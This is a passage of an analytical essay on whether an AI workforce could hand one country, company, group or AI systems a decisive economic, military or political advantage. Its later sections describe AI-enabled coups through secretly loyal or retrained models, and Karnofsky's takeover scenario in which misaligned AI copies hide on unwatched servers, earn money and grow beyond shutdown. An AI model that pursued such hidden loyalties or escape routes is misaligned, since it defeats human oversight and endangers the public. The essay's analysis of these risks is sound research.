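That result holds only for countries that neither trade nor learn from each other. If the smaller countries trade with each other, they grow as one unit. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world, as a bloc, would be three times its size and would outgrow it. Forethought concludes that the leader has to start with more than half of world output. It considers this plausible because Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

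No country can make everything it needs. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print them. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would stay as large relative to other countries, and if its economy then doubled every year, it would soon recover the loss. The threat to stop trading alone might win it better terms. A gradual separation would reduce output less and seems more likely. But a government would have to accept the loss before knowing whether rapid growth would follow, and voters might not be willing to wait.

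Investment abroad would spread the growth too. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. An American AI system might earn the most by directing German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. American companies could still own the factories and collect the profits, but the German government could tax or seize them. National output would therefore be a poor measure of advantage.

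The objection that worries Forethought most is that followers can copy what a leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built on American companies' training methods to make its R1 model. If a company sells access to a model, rivals can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a chip or robot can take it apart to learn how it works. To stop this, a government would have to ban its own companies from making many profitable sales.

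From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial technology from spreading by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the bans as futile. Its share of world output still rose during the industrial revolution, so leaks don't rule out a large lead. But they make it much harder to reach 99 per cent of world output, the figure in Forethought's simplest case.

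If a bloc with 51 per cent of the world economy can outgrow the other 49 per cent, half of the bloc could later outgrow the rest of it. Countries that foresaw this might refuse to join. Forethought doubts that this concern would stop a bloc with a common ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a split.

The post tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. In the most likely version, a bloc of the United States and its allies would outgrow authoritarian countries by extending the current export controls on chips. The advantage would then belong to the bloc, and the United States would still have to bargain with the allies whose machines and materials it needed. After the economic contest, a country that had got far ahead might make its lead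 permanent by claiming resources in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes unused.

### One company against the world

In an appendix, Forethought considers the same question for a single company and judges the outcome unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to use it to build factories and machines before a competitor caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company started with $1 trillion of it and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion.

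The post itself estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, the company's $1 trillion would grow to $1.7 trillion in nine months, and overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years even if its stock stopped growing. A later note in the post calls the scenario more plausible, but only by assuming AI developed after a burst of automated software research, and that AI would probably be well beyond human level. The earlier estimate is the relevant one for a company with human-level workers. It makes outgrowing the world look hopeless, and governments would also have years to notice.

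### Who would collect the gains

A company can create enormous wealth with AI but keep little of it. A day's programming might cost $400 from an engineer and $80 from an AI worker, figures within the ranges Epoch found for 2025. A seller with no competitors could charge $390 and keep nearly all the savings. If several sellers had equally good AI, competition would push the price towards $80 and the customer would save $320. The customer's competitors would soon save the same amount, and much of the gain would go to the public through lower prices. Forethought applies the same reasoning to nations, arguing that a single American AI company could take most of the gains from trade with German manufacturers, but that the manufacturers might take most of them if several AI companies competed.

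The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen rapidly, which suggests that users have received much of the gains so far. A model owner's best chance of keeping the gains is probably to stay ahead of rivals in quality.

Chip makers do well while chips are scarce. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first and ordinary returns once the world has built enough of it, although they warn that this could take a long time. Resources that nobody can make more of, such as minerals or land, would keep their value. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource to their model, its owners collect 10 per cent of all income in their example however much output grows, and the shortage eventually stops growth.

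Workers fare worst in these models. In Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years, before machines can do everything. Wages can recover if a long tail of difficult tasks remains to be automated. In another of their scenarios, a burst of automation pushes wages down until around the ninth year, when enough new capital has built up to make workers scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the same simulations, stresses that labour's share of income falls sharply on the way to full automation.

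Most governments rely heavily on taxing wages, so if AI replaced many workers, a country could become much richer while its government struggled to raise revenue. To pay for an army or an alliance with the gains from AI, the government would have to find a way to tax profits and computing power, which companies can move abroad more easily than workers can move. A government with many data centres on its territory is better placed to collect these taxes than one whose country has only the customers.

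### Countries that make AI and countries that rent it

A country without its own AI could still gain a lot by renting AI workers from foreign companies. If several companies competed for its business, the hourly fee might be far below what the work was worth. But the country could come to depend on a supplier more than the supplier depended on it, since a supplier that cut it off would lose only a customer. If rented AI workers supplied 30 per cent of the country's labour, losing them overnight would cut output by about 22 per cent in the production function at the start of this section, until people or other machines replaced them.

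Negele and colleagues see Europe heading towards a choice between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation. Europe hosts only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Its AI companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the best, and its data centres pay much more for electricity than American ones do. The lag in models is perhaps a smaller problem than the shortage of computing power, because a country cut off from the best AI could get by for a while on year-old models, but not without the chips to run them.

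AI suppliers also depend on the countries they supply, at least at first. They need ASML's machines and other countries' factories, so a supplier that cut Europe off might run short of chips. Negele and colleagues judge that Europe's main levers give it limited influence. That influence would also shrink over time if the leader used its AI workforce to learn to make the parts it now imports. A country that rents AI would do well to use at least two suppliers from rival countries, though in a crisis each supplier's government might ask for something in return.

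### The economy of 2026

The evidence so far looks much more like the start of Jones and Tonetti's slow case than the start of their fast one. The fast simulation starts with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about double the actual trend. Use of AI is spreading quickly, but large organisations that scale up agents don't necessarily produce more. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, code review became the new weak link.

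Revenue growth is the best evidence for the view that an AI workforce could let one country or company outgrow its rivals. Li and Bye project that AI companies' revenue will grow fivefold a year to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which implies an annual rate of roughly $200 billion at the end of 2026. Both figures are unaudited, and the 2026 figure is only inferred from the projection. It would equal about 0.2 per cent of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. Two more years of fivefold growth would bring that share to nearly 5 per cent, enough to show up in the national accounts of a country that was home to most of the sellers.

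Revenue is an imperfect measure of advantage because it leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price and includes money they used to spend on other software.

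## Could either route give a decisive military advantage?

A country that slowly outgrows its rivals gives them years to arm, find allies or attack first. A military lead could matter sooner, because a single war can decide which country dominates. An AI workforce could operate far more weapons than a country's soldiers could. Superhuman tools could help an ordinary army find targets, plan campaigns or design weapons. How much either would help depends on the opponent, above all on whether it has nuclear weapons.

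### Numbers against quality

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how numbers trade against quality in a battle of attrition. Suppose one side has A units, each destroying enemy units at rate a, and the other has B units with rate b. The first side then loses units at rate bB and the second at rate aA. It follows that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle, so the side with the larger term is the one left standing. In other words,

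fighting strength = quality × number²

A larger side both does more damage and has fewer enemies left to shoot at it. As a result, a side whose units are a quarter as good as the enemy's needs only twice as many to be equal.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an account of research at RAND, an American policy institute, gives the example of 300 robotic fighters against 950 simpler drones. If each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left. The margin is thin, though, and the fighters would win if each were eleven times as effective as a drone.

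Robots make it cheaper to field a large force. The RAND researchers estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. A country could therefore buy 4.7 robotic fighters for the price of one J-20, which under the square law would make up for each being 22 times less effective. The researchers doubt that any country could build aircraft that much better than a capable enemy's. Their benchmark is Germany's Me 262 jet of 1945, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang, an advantage that three Mustangs for every Me 262 would have offset.

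The square law fails when units can't all fight at once. In a mountain pass only the front ranks fight, so strength is quality times number rather than quality times number squared. The same holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a bigger force gives the enemy more to hit. Under that rule the 300 fighters beat the 950 drones and have about 190 aircraft left. The square law also fails if one side can shoot from beyond the other's range, since drones that never get to fire add nothing to their side's strength. It also assumes a fight to the finish, whereas real commanders disperse, retreat or give up.

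The main difficulty for the replication route is that a copy of an AI adds no fighting strength until it has something to fly or steer. Copying removes the years it takes to train a pilot, but somebody still has to build the aircraft. Ukraine makes and launches about 4 million drones a year, according to *America's Battlefield Dominance Is Under Serious Threat*, an NDTV opinion column by Max Hastings. The US Army buys 50,000 a year and is due to reach 340,000 in 2027. Although the United States has most of the world's newest AI chips, even at the 2027 rate its army would get only about a twelfth as many new drones for AI pilots to fly as Ukraine gets now.

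### Four contests

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), seven RAND researchers examine contests besides numbers that are part of most wars. They expect cheap uncrewed systems to become more competitive with expensive ones for some tasks, while the expensive ones keep important roles, according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of the same title.

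AI helps the finder by quickly combining reports from many sensors, but the hider can use AI too. The researchers imagine "fog of war machines" that direct swarms of decoys, produce fake radio traffic and move troops while no satellite is overhead. The hider also benefits because combining sensor reports is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. If three sensors each report the same 10 vehicles, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up the reports. With 20 vehicles, there are about 6 × 10³⁶. Good shortcuts often work, so this difficulty doesn't protect every vehicle. But a clever hider can look for cases where the shortcuts fail, and more computing power alone won't guarantee an answer in time.

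The researchers think armies that use AI will probably keep the present compromise on command, in which senior officers set the aims and local ones choose the means, because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't. They don't expect AI to favour either a single brilliant machine at headquarters or swarms that decide everything for themselves. Even a million AI copies of a good staff officer would not change this much if the enemy could jam the links between them.

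Cyber attackers currently have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders must protect everything. The researchers think AI could reduce that advantage in the long run by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws. Attackers will still get in sometimes, and an AI system that guards a network gives them a new and very valuable target.

An outright win looks fairly unlikely, because in three of the four contests the weaker side can use the same technology to make the stronger side's task harder. The researchers advise the United States to plan for sophisticated opponents who adapt, and not to count on an unassailable lead from having AI first. They call their assessment preliminary, and it rests more on reasoning than on trials. It also assumes the opponent has decent AI. Against an opponent without AI, the finder might win easily for some years.

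### Better judgement in an ordinary army

The coupling route would put a superhuman planner or analyst beside ordinary officers with ordinary weapons. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security officials, explains how such a planner could produce a sudden advantage. Some moves look good at first and turn out to be mistakes only several decisions later. For example, an army might advance quickly and then be unable to supply its front. If one side reliably sees six decisions ahead and the trouble appears at the eighth, an opponent who sees eight ahead can set a trap that the first side can't avoid.

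Adding computing power extends this kind of foresight slowly. If each decision has ten serious options and the planner checks them all, every further step takes ten times as much computation. A country with a hundred times its rival's chips could plan only two steps further ahead. Two steps would be enough in the example above, but only if the planner knew what the enemy could do and how its own side would perform.

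The political scientist James Fearon doubts that planners can know enough. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He gives the example of a general who privately tosses a coin to choose a line of attack, a choice no machine can predict before the order goes out. Whether a war will start, or turn nuclear, depends on a vast number of interactions that nobody can observe. Pruet and colleagues report that AI now forecasts world events about as accurately as experts do. But Fearon points out that the most important military events have almost no precedents, so a commander would have trouble telling whether an AI's forecast was excellent or badly misleading.

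Speed might give an advantage even without better foresight. An essay in Small Wars Journal describes a hypothetical war between two militaries run by AGI, in which the side that slows down for human decisions has its forces shattered. This seems plausible in cyberspace, where an attack arrives almost at once, but less so where weapons or troops have to travel. If a staff takes ten minutes to choose a target and the missile takes twenty to reach it, instant decisions save a third of the time. That is valuable, but a rival can compensate by adding launchers or moving its forces more often.

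A country also has to attack successfully to conquer anyone, and better surveillance may make that harder. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders on land, because attackers have to cross open ground and expose themselves to accurate fire. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) agrees that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces for an attack, but he believes drone swarms could make attacks viable again if commanders had a clear idea of how to use them.

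Ukraine's experience so far fits Fearon's guess better. NDTV reports that Ukraine's sea drones cost about $300,000 each and have sunk 13 Russian vessels. Drones of all kinds cause most Russian casualties and have helped Ukraine, a much smaller country, fight Russia almost to a standstill. That is a great strategic gain for Ukraine, but drones have not let either side overrun the other. The war is only indirect evidence about AI, because *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes the drones as semi-autonomous, and much of their effect comes from being cheap and numerous.

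The 2026 American campaign against Iran tested a strong military with AI against a weaker opponent. Scharre (2026), in *خسارة حرب المستقبل*, an essay translated into Arabic, reports that US forces controlled the air and made more than 13,000 strikes. In 39 days Iran still launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and kept control of the Strait of Hormuz. Scharre, a former Pentagon official, concludes that the United States did not achieve its aims although it was far stronger by every measure. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, likewise calls the campaign a failure of air power, "even AI-aided".

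The costs help explain why. A Shahed drone costs Iran $7,000 to $35,000, according to NDTV, and the Patriot missile that shoots one down costs about $4 million. If all 4,400 drones were Shaheds, they cost Iran at most $154 million. One E-3 radar aircraft that Iran destroyed with a missile cost $300 million. Better target selection doesn't change these prices much. The Iranian government could also still choose whether to give in, although a larger AI-run force that found every launcher might have left it with fewer ways to resist.

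The armed forces also have to absorb the tools. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation, and compared the present situation to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks to adopting AI in the US military. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system was assigned to build courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. The US Army has tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years, but Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that its effect on officers' thinking and decisions remains unexplored. If the AI's advice is bad, acting on it faster would leave an army worse off.

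### Earlier lopsided victories

Armies have won crushing victories with better tools and ordinary generals. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Soviet theorists in the 1980s feared that American sensors and precision weapons would cancel the Soviet Union's advantage in troop numbers. Their fears seemed justified in the Gulf War of 1991. After more than five weeks of bombing, an American-led coalition drove Iraq's large army out of Kuwait in about 100 hours of ground fighting and lost only a few hundred soldiers.

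The 1991 Gulf War is probably the best precedent for coupling, because the coalition won without needing superhuman planners. But it had five months to assemble its forces undisturbed, and its opponent was a medium-sized country with poorly trained troops and no nuclear weapons. The coalition's aim was also limited, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Rivals that watched the war could prepare for the next one, as China did by building missiles that can reach American bases in the Pacific.

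The Spanish conquests in the Americas look more like complete domination. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the AI 2027 scenario, has treated these conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. In his view, the Spaniards had better weapons, experience from earlier conquests and skill at exploiting local quarrels, so they didn't need minds far better than their opponents'. Copies of an AI system could share experience even more easily than the conquistadors did.

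Critics of the comparison put more weight on disease and allies. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population during the war, and tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs fought beside Cortés. The Inca empire had just been through a civil war. Such conquests are also easy to overrate because the failures are less famous. Pánfilo de Narváez led roughly 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico.

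The critics seem to have the stronger argument about how much Spanish technology and skill achieved. Kokotajlo's point about alliances still holds, though, because using other people's armies is a way to win. An AI workforce could help a government identify discontented groups and negotiate with many of them at once. But modern governments watch their rivals' new weapons closely and can buy or copy many of them, whereas the Incas apparently knew little about what had happened in Mexico.

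### Weapons from automated research

An AI workforce could design new weapons as well as use existing ones. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND put the sudden appearance of "decisive wonder weapons" first on their list of five hard national security problems posed by AGI. Fearon quotes this claim in order to dispute it. The argument for taking the possibility seriously is that discoveries have upset military balances before, often unexpectedly, and AI might produce them faster than armed forces can respond.

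Pruet and colleagues give the example of finding submarines. If by 2030 AI were making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, the field would have made a century's progress by 2040. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, but detection technology would already be fifty years ahead of the level now expected at the end of that submarine's service. Better superconductors might contribute by making very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. AI has begun to show promise in the search for such materials, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

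Such work might also be hard to notice. Large weapons projects used to need thousands of scientists, whose movements and publications gave rivals some warning. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre with little for outsiders to observe. The United States could easily afford this work, since its Defense Department planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025. That budget would cover about 730,000 agents working nonstop at $22 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid for its automated researchers, but it would leave no money for prototypes.

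The tenfold speed is a demanding assumption, however. Under the exponents economists use to account for duplicated research, a tenfold speedup would take 22 to 100 times as many researchers of the same quality. Replication might supply them. But if building detectors and trying them at sea makes up even a tenth of the work and stays at today's pace, Amdahl's law caps the overall gain at tenfold, however fast the rest becomes. Scientists also disagree about whether AI will speed up discovery that much. Pruet and colleagues contrast Microsoft's goal of compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25 with a warning from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that better predictions from wrong theories could leave a field stuck.

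A successful design then has to become a working force. In Fearon's example of a brilliant idea for drone swarms, someone has to build factories and settle thousands of small questions about production, and the armed forces have to settle thousands more about training and use. People and organisations disagree about these choices and hold back information, and no amount of intelligence removes the disagreements. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefit may go to whoever uses AI to make its defence industry radically more efficient. A government with many competent AI workers would have a good chance of doing that, but rivals could see the factories and start their own.

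### Nuclear retaliation

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of racing to superintelligence, sets two strict requirements for a decisive military advantage. The leader's capability must advance so fast that rivals' own projects can't keep up, and it must leave a nuclear power unable to credibly threaten retaliation. A country sure of winning a war might still not fight it if the loser could destroy one of its cities.

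Katzke and Futerman chose superintelligence as the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. They assume that it could meet the conditions but don't argue that it would. With AGI, they think a state might gain more by spreading it through the economy than by developing it first. Several narrow superhuman systems might bring similar economic benefits. If those gains came gradually, other states could probably maintain rough military parity. On that reasoning, both routes would usually fail the first condition, even without considering nuclear weapons.

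North Korea shows how much protection nuclear weapons give. Its population is about 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny by comparison, yet nobody can safely invade it. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. Even a country with an economy nine times the size of all others combined could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

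To escape this, the leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons before they were used or stop nearly all of them from arriving. If a first strike has to destroy n weapons and has an independent chance q of destroying each, the chance that none survives is qⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | 10 weapons | 50 weapons | 200 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
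| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Even in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, the attacker runs an 18 per cent risk of losing at least one city. It also couldn't find out in advance which row it was in, because the strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same moment, and nobody can rehearse that against a real enemy. In practice, the failures wouldn't be independent, because one software fault could leave dozens of weapons intact.

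The target would respond to any improvement in the attacker's odds, perhaps by adding decoys, keeping more bombers in the air or moving its submarines. Fearon repeats a suggestion that countries worried about transparent oceans could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. A cyber attack on the command system might help an attacker, but the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The target could also isolate critical systems more strictly from outside networks.

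A near-perfect defence looks even harder. A mix of decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably could overwhelm the defenders' tracking. A country that lost confidence in its missiles could deliver weapons in other ways. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part out of concern about American missile defences.

Fearon deliberately uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence. If he is right that even a superintelligence could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, human-level AI has much less chance. Extra copies of such an AI could study more satellite images and build more sensors, which might move an attacker down a row in the table. A coupled system that made submarines visible would do more, since submarines are the hardest weapons to find, but the mobile launchers and bombers would remain. Fearon thinks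 only something close to mind control over enemy leaders might succeed, and nothing AI has achieved in persuasion comes near that.

Fearon's argument is weaker for small arsenals and short periods. A new nuclear state with ten launchers might face a 90 per cent chance of losing them all, and it could take years to build more. A leader who was willing to gamble, or who believed war was coming anyway, might attack at those odds. Even a false belief that a rival would soon be able to carry out such a strike could make a crisis more dangerous. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely for both political and technical reasons, but he doesn't rule it out. He expects efforts to restore secure retaliation to be costly and risky.

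Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a conventional lead over them could be decisive in the ordinary sense of winning a war. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh from a non-nuclear opponent. An attacker that could also disable the other side's communications and sensors while protecting its own might win very quickly, though Fearon isn't sure this is realistic. But many non-nuclear countries have a nuclear-armed ally, and an attacker would have to guess how much that ally would risk to defend them. Between nuclear powers, the same kind of lead would matter mainly in a fight over an island or a border district that neither side cared about enough to risk losing a city.

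## Could a small group, or the AI systems themselves, seize power this way?

Nuclear weapons deter foreign armies, but they don't protect a government from its own officers, or citizens from their own government. Someone who tries to seize power at home, however, needs many people to go along with it. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, millions of workers went on strike, and he gave up within a week. The plotters who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

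AI workers could let a ruler or a plotter do without many of the people who might refuse to help. The AI workers would have to be obedient and reasonably competent, but they would not need to be smarter than the officials and soldiers they replaced.

### Fewer people to persuade

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that somebody talks. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving the plot away, a plot among n people has a 0.99ⁿ chance of staying secret, which is 82 per cent for 20 people and less than 1 per cent for 500. Replacing 480 of the 500 with AI workers would therefore help a plotter a lot, even if the AI workers were mediocre.

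Keeping power takes people too. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff, not counting informers, to watch 16 million people. Much of their work was reading letters, listening to calls and writing reports, which AI can increasingly do. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic has paid for an agent, running agents for as many hours as 90,000 employees work would cost about $4 billion a year, which many governments could afford. But until robots can do physical work reliably, a government that has replaced every clerk and analyst still depends on police and soldiers to arrest people, and on technicians to keep its data centres running.

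The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introducing a 2025 podcast interview with Tom Davidson, argues that this dependence helped democracy flourish, because industrial countries needed educated and informed citizens to use new technology and stay competitive. It says AGI could reverse the trend. But while needing people's work limits what a ruler can do to them, it doesn't guarantee them a vote. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were industrial states that needed skilled workers and gave them no say.

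### Coups with an AI workforce

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, 2025) gives the fullest account of how someone might exploit this, and identifies three risk factors. First, leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Second, the people who build AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that military robots, for example, pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Third, a few people could have sole use of AI that is superhuman at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and build up their power until a coup is possible.

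The danger of someone having sole use of superhuman abilities falls under the coupling route if those abilities are in separate tools. The other two dangers require only competent AI workers. The paper assumes AI that is more capable than people across the board, so its overall estimate of the danger doesn't apply to human-level systems, but its argument about loyal replacements largely does.

The likeliest plotters already have part of what they need. The last column below is an inference from the paper's argument.

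| Who might act | What they already have | What AI would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| A head of government | Legal authority over the army and police | Staff who obey the leader even against the law |
| Senior military officers | Weapons and a chain of command | Crews who don't refuse, and officials to run the country afterwards |
| The head of an AI company | The models and control over their training | A way to command force, such as a hidden loyalty in systems sold to the army |

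Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to write and enforce rules against helping with coups, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several other parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

The advice to use several suppliers matters because copies of one model tend to act alike. If each of a thousand soldiers has a 5 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, about 50 will refuse, and their example may spread. A thousand copies of one model, given the same order, will usually either all refuse or all obey. A model that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than most armies have had. But someone planning a coup could order a single change to its training that removed the refusal from every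 copy. With three independent suppliers, a plotter would have to corrupt all three or win with only part of the force.

The strongest reason to doubt that a small group or AI systems could seize power this way is that replacing human soldiers with machines takes years and happens in plain view. Officers have an interest in keeping their jobs, and armed forces have trouble adopting even the tools they want. While half the force is still human, those soldiers can fight the machines. On the other hand, officials who fear a foreign rival may approve each step, such as buying a few thousand autonomous drones, as ordinary defence policy, without anyone deciding that the army should be able to act against the public.

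A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* warns that a human coup might also give misaligned AI systems an opportunity to take power themselves, because anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily use people to check it in the meantime. Misaligned systems are ones whose aims conflict with their owner's.

### Losing power without a coup

People could lose much of their influence even if nobody plotted against them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they can't run without people. Voters and customers also deliberately push them to do so, but much of this influence depends on people's work being needed. In the United States, about 60 per cent of output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI did the work,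 most of the money now paid to workers would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of the economy shrinks, but they don't necessarily become poorer. For example, if an economy grew tenfold while labour's share of it fell from 60 per cent to 6, total wages would still buy as much as before. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become hard to afford.

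Companies that keep people in charge of decisions would lose business to those that don't. Young people would also have less reason to spend years learning a job that AI might soon do, which would make society even more dependent on AI. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens and could use AI to influence their beliefs. Wealthy people and companies could then use their political influence to block attempts to reverse the change.

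*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this with the "resource curse". A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its people's schooling and health because its income doesn't depend on their work. Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to have the same effect on governments and companies. Norway is the usual counterexample, since it was a stable democracy when it found oil and still is one. Most rich democracies would likewise have their institutions in place before AI arrives. But Norway still needs Norwegians as nurses, teachers, soldiers and engineers, so its example is weak evidence about how a government that needs hardly anybody would behave.

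The philosopher Jedlička (2026) gives the most direct scholarly reply in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios follow the technology and leave out the people who would fight over it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, he writes, each loss of influence only leads to further losses, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that real societies notice such changes and organise. They may also react before the technology arrives, much as depositors who believe a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a rupture caused by people's expectations of very advanced AI.

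The criticism is partly fair, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. The disagreement seems to be about timing. A general strike defeated Kapp because Germany couldn't function without the strikers. People who resist while most work still needs them have that kind of power, and the conflicts Jedlička describes could then change the outcome. Once AI has replaced most of them, a strike would do the government little harm. Jedlička shows that the process is unlikely to go smoothly, but not that the people resisting would win.

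Dependence on AI can also become hard to undo before anyone has decided to give up control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the danger as a property of the whole arrangement of people, institutions, infrastructure and incentives around a model. On this view, delegation threatens people's influence when they no longer have a practical way to contest or replace the systems. One could check this office by office. For a tax authority that uses an AI system, one could check whether a citizen can appeal an unjust decision to someone with the power to overrule it, and whether the authority still employs enough people to do the work without the system.

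### Could the copies take over?

The argument that AI systems of ordinary human ability could overpower everyone comes mainly from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that there would be an enormous number of copies of human-level AI systems, that they would share the aim of overthrowing humanity, and that they would get hold of resources people couldn't take back. His argument doesn't rely on the usual story of a superintelligence with irresistible weapons.

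Karnofsky works out how many copies the training hardware could run, with figures adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He assumes 10³⁰ operations to train a human-level system and 10¹⁴ a second to run one. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

copies running for a year = 10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

That would be more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, and equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

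Critics have disputed whether anyone could afford this. One first wrote that the training run would cost much more than all the world's wealth, which he then estimated at about $100 trillion, but he corrected the comparison after a reader found an error. At the 2021 price of one dollar per 10¹⁷ operations, the run would cost $10 trillion, which the corrected version compares with world wealth of $510 trillion. Running the copies for a year takes the same number of operations, so it would cost another $10 trillion, or about $32,000 per copy.

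No company could come close to spending ten trillion dollars today, but Karnofsky was writing about 2036. If the price of computing halves every two and a half to four years, the run would cost $160 billion to $740 billion by then. Cotra assumed that nobody would spend more than about $100 billion on one run even in 2040, and Karnofsky acknowledges that his 10³⁰ is about ten times her central estimate of the computing that would be available in 2036. He also assumes that running each copy takes a tenth as much computing as her central figure. With her central figures for both, the same calculation gives 3 million copies. Karnofsky notes that her central assumptions about training would raise his total, but they would also delay human-level AI.

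Three million skilled workers could do a great deal of harm, but humans would still far outnumber them. The critic who got the cost wrong also doubts that anyone could usefully manage hundreds of millions of new workers within a year. He still thinks a takeover is plausible and wouldn't require that many.

### Resources out of reach

Karnofsky suggests that rebelling AI copies might acquire a "headquarters" before people could switch off their servers. This could be property that human allies rent for them or computers whose owners don't realise what is running there. From there the copies could earn money, buy more hardware and eventually become too dangerous to attack, as many fairly small countries are now.

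Running more agents makes secrecy harder. At $22 an hour, a thousand agents running nonstop cost about $190 million a year, which a financial firm could spend on computing without attracting much attention. A million would cost about $190 billion, and somebody would notice the electricity use. A hidden group would therefore probably start small and need time to grow.

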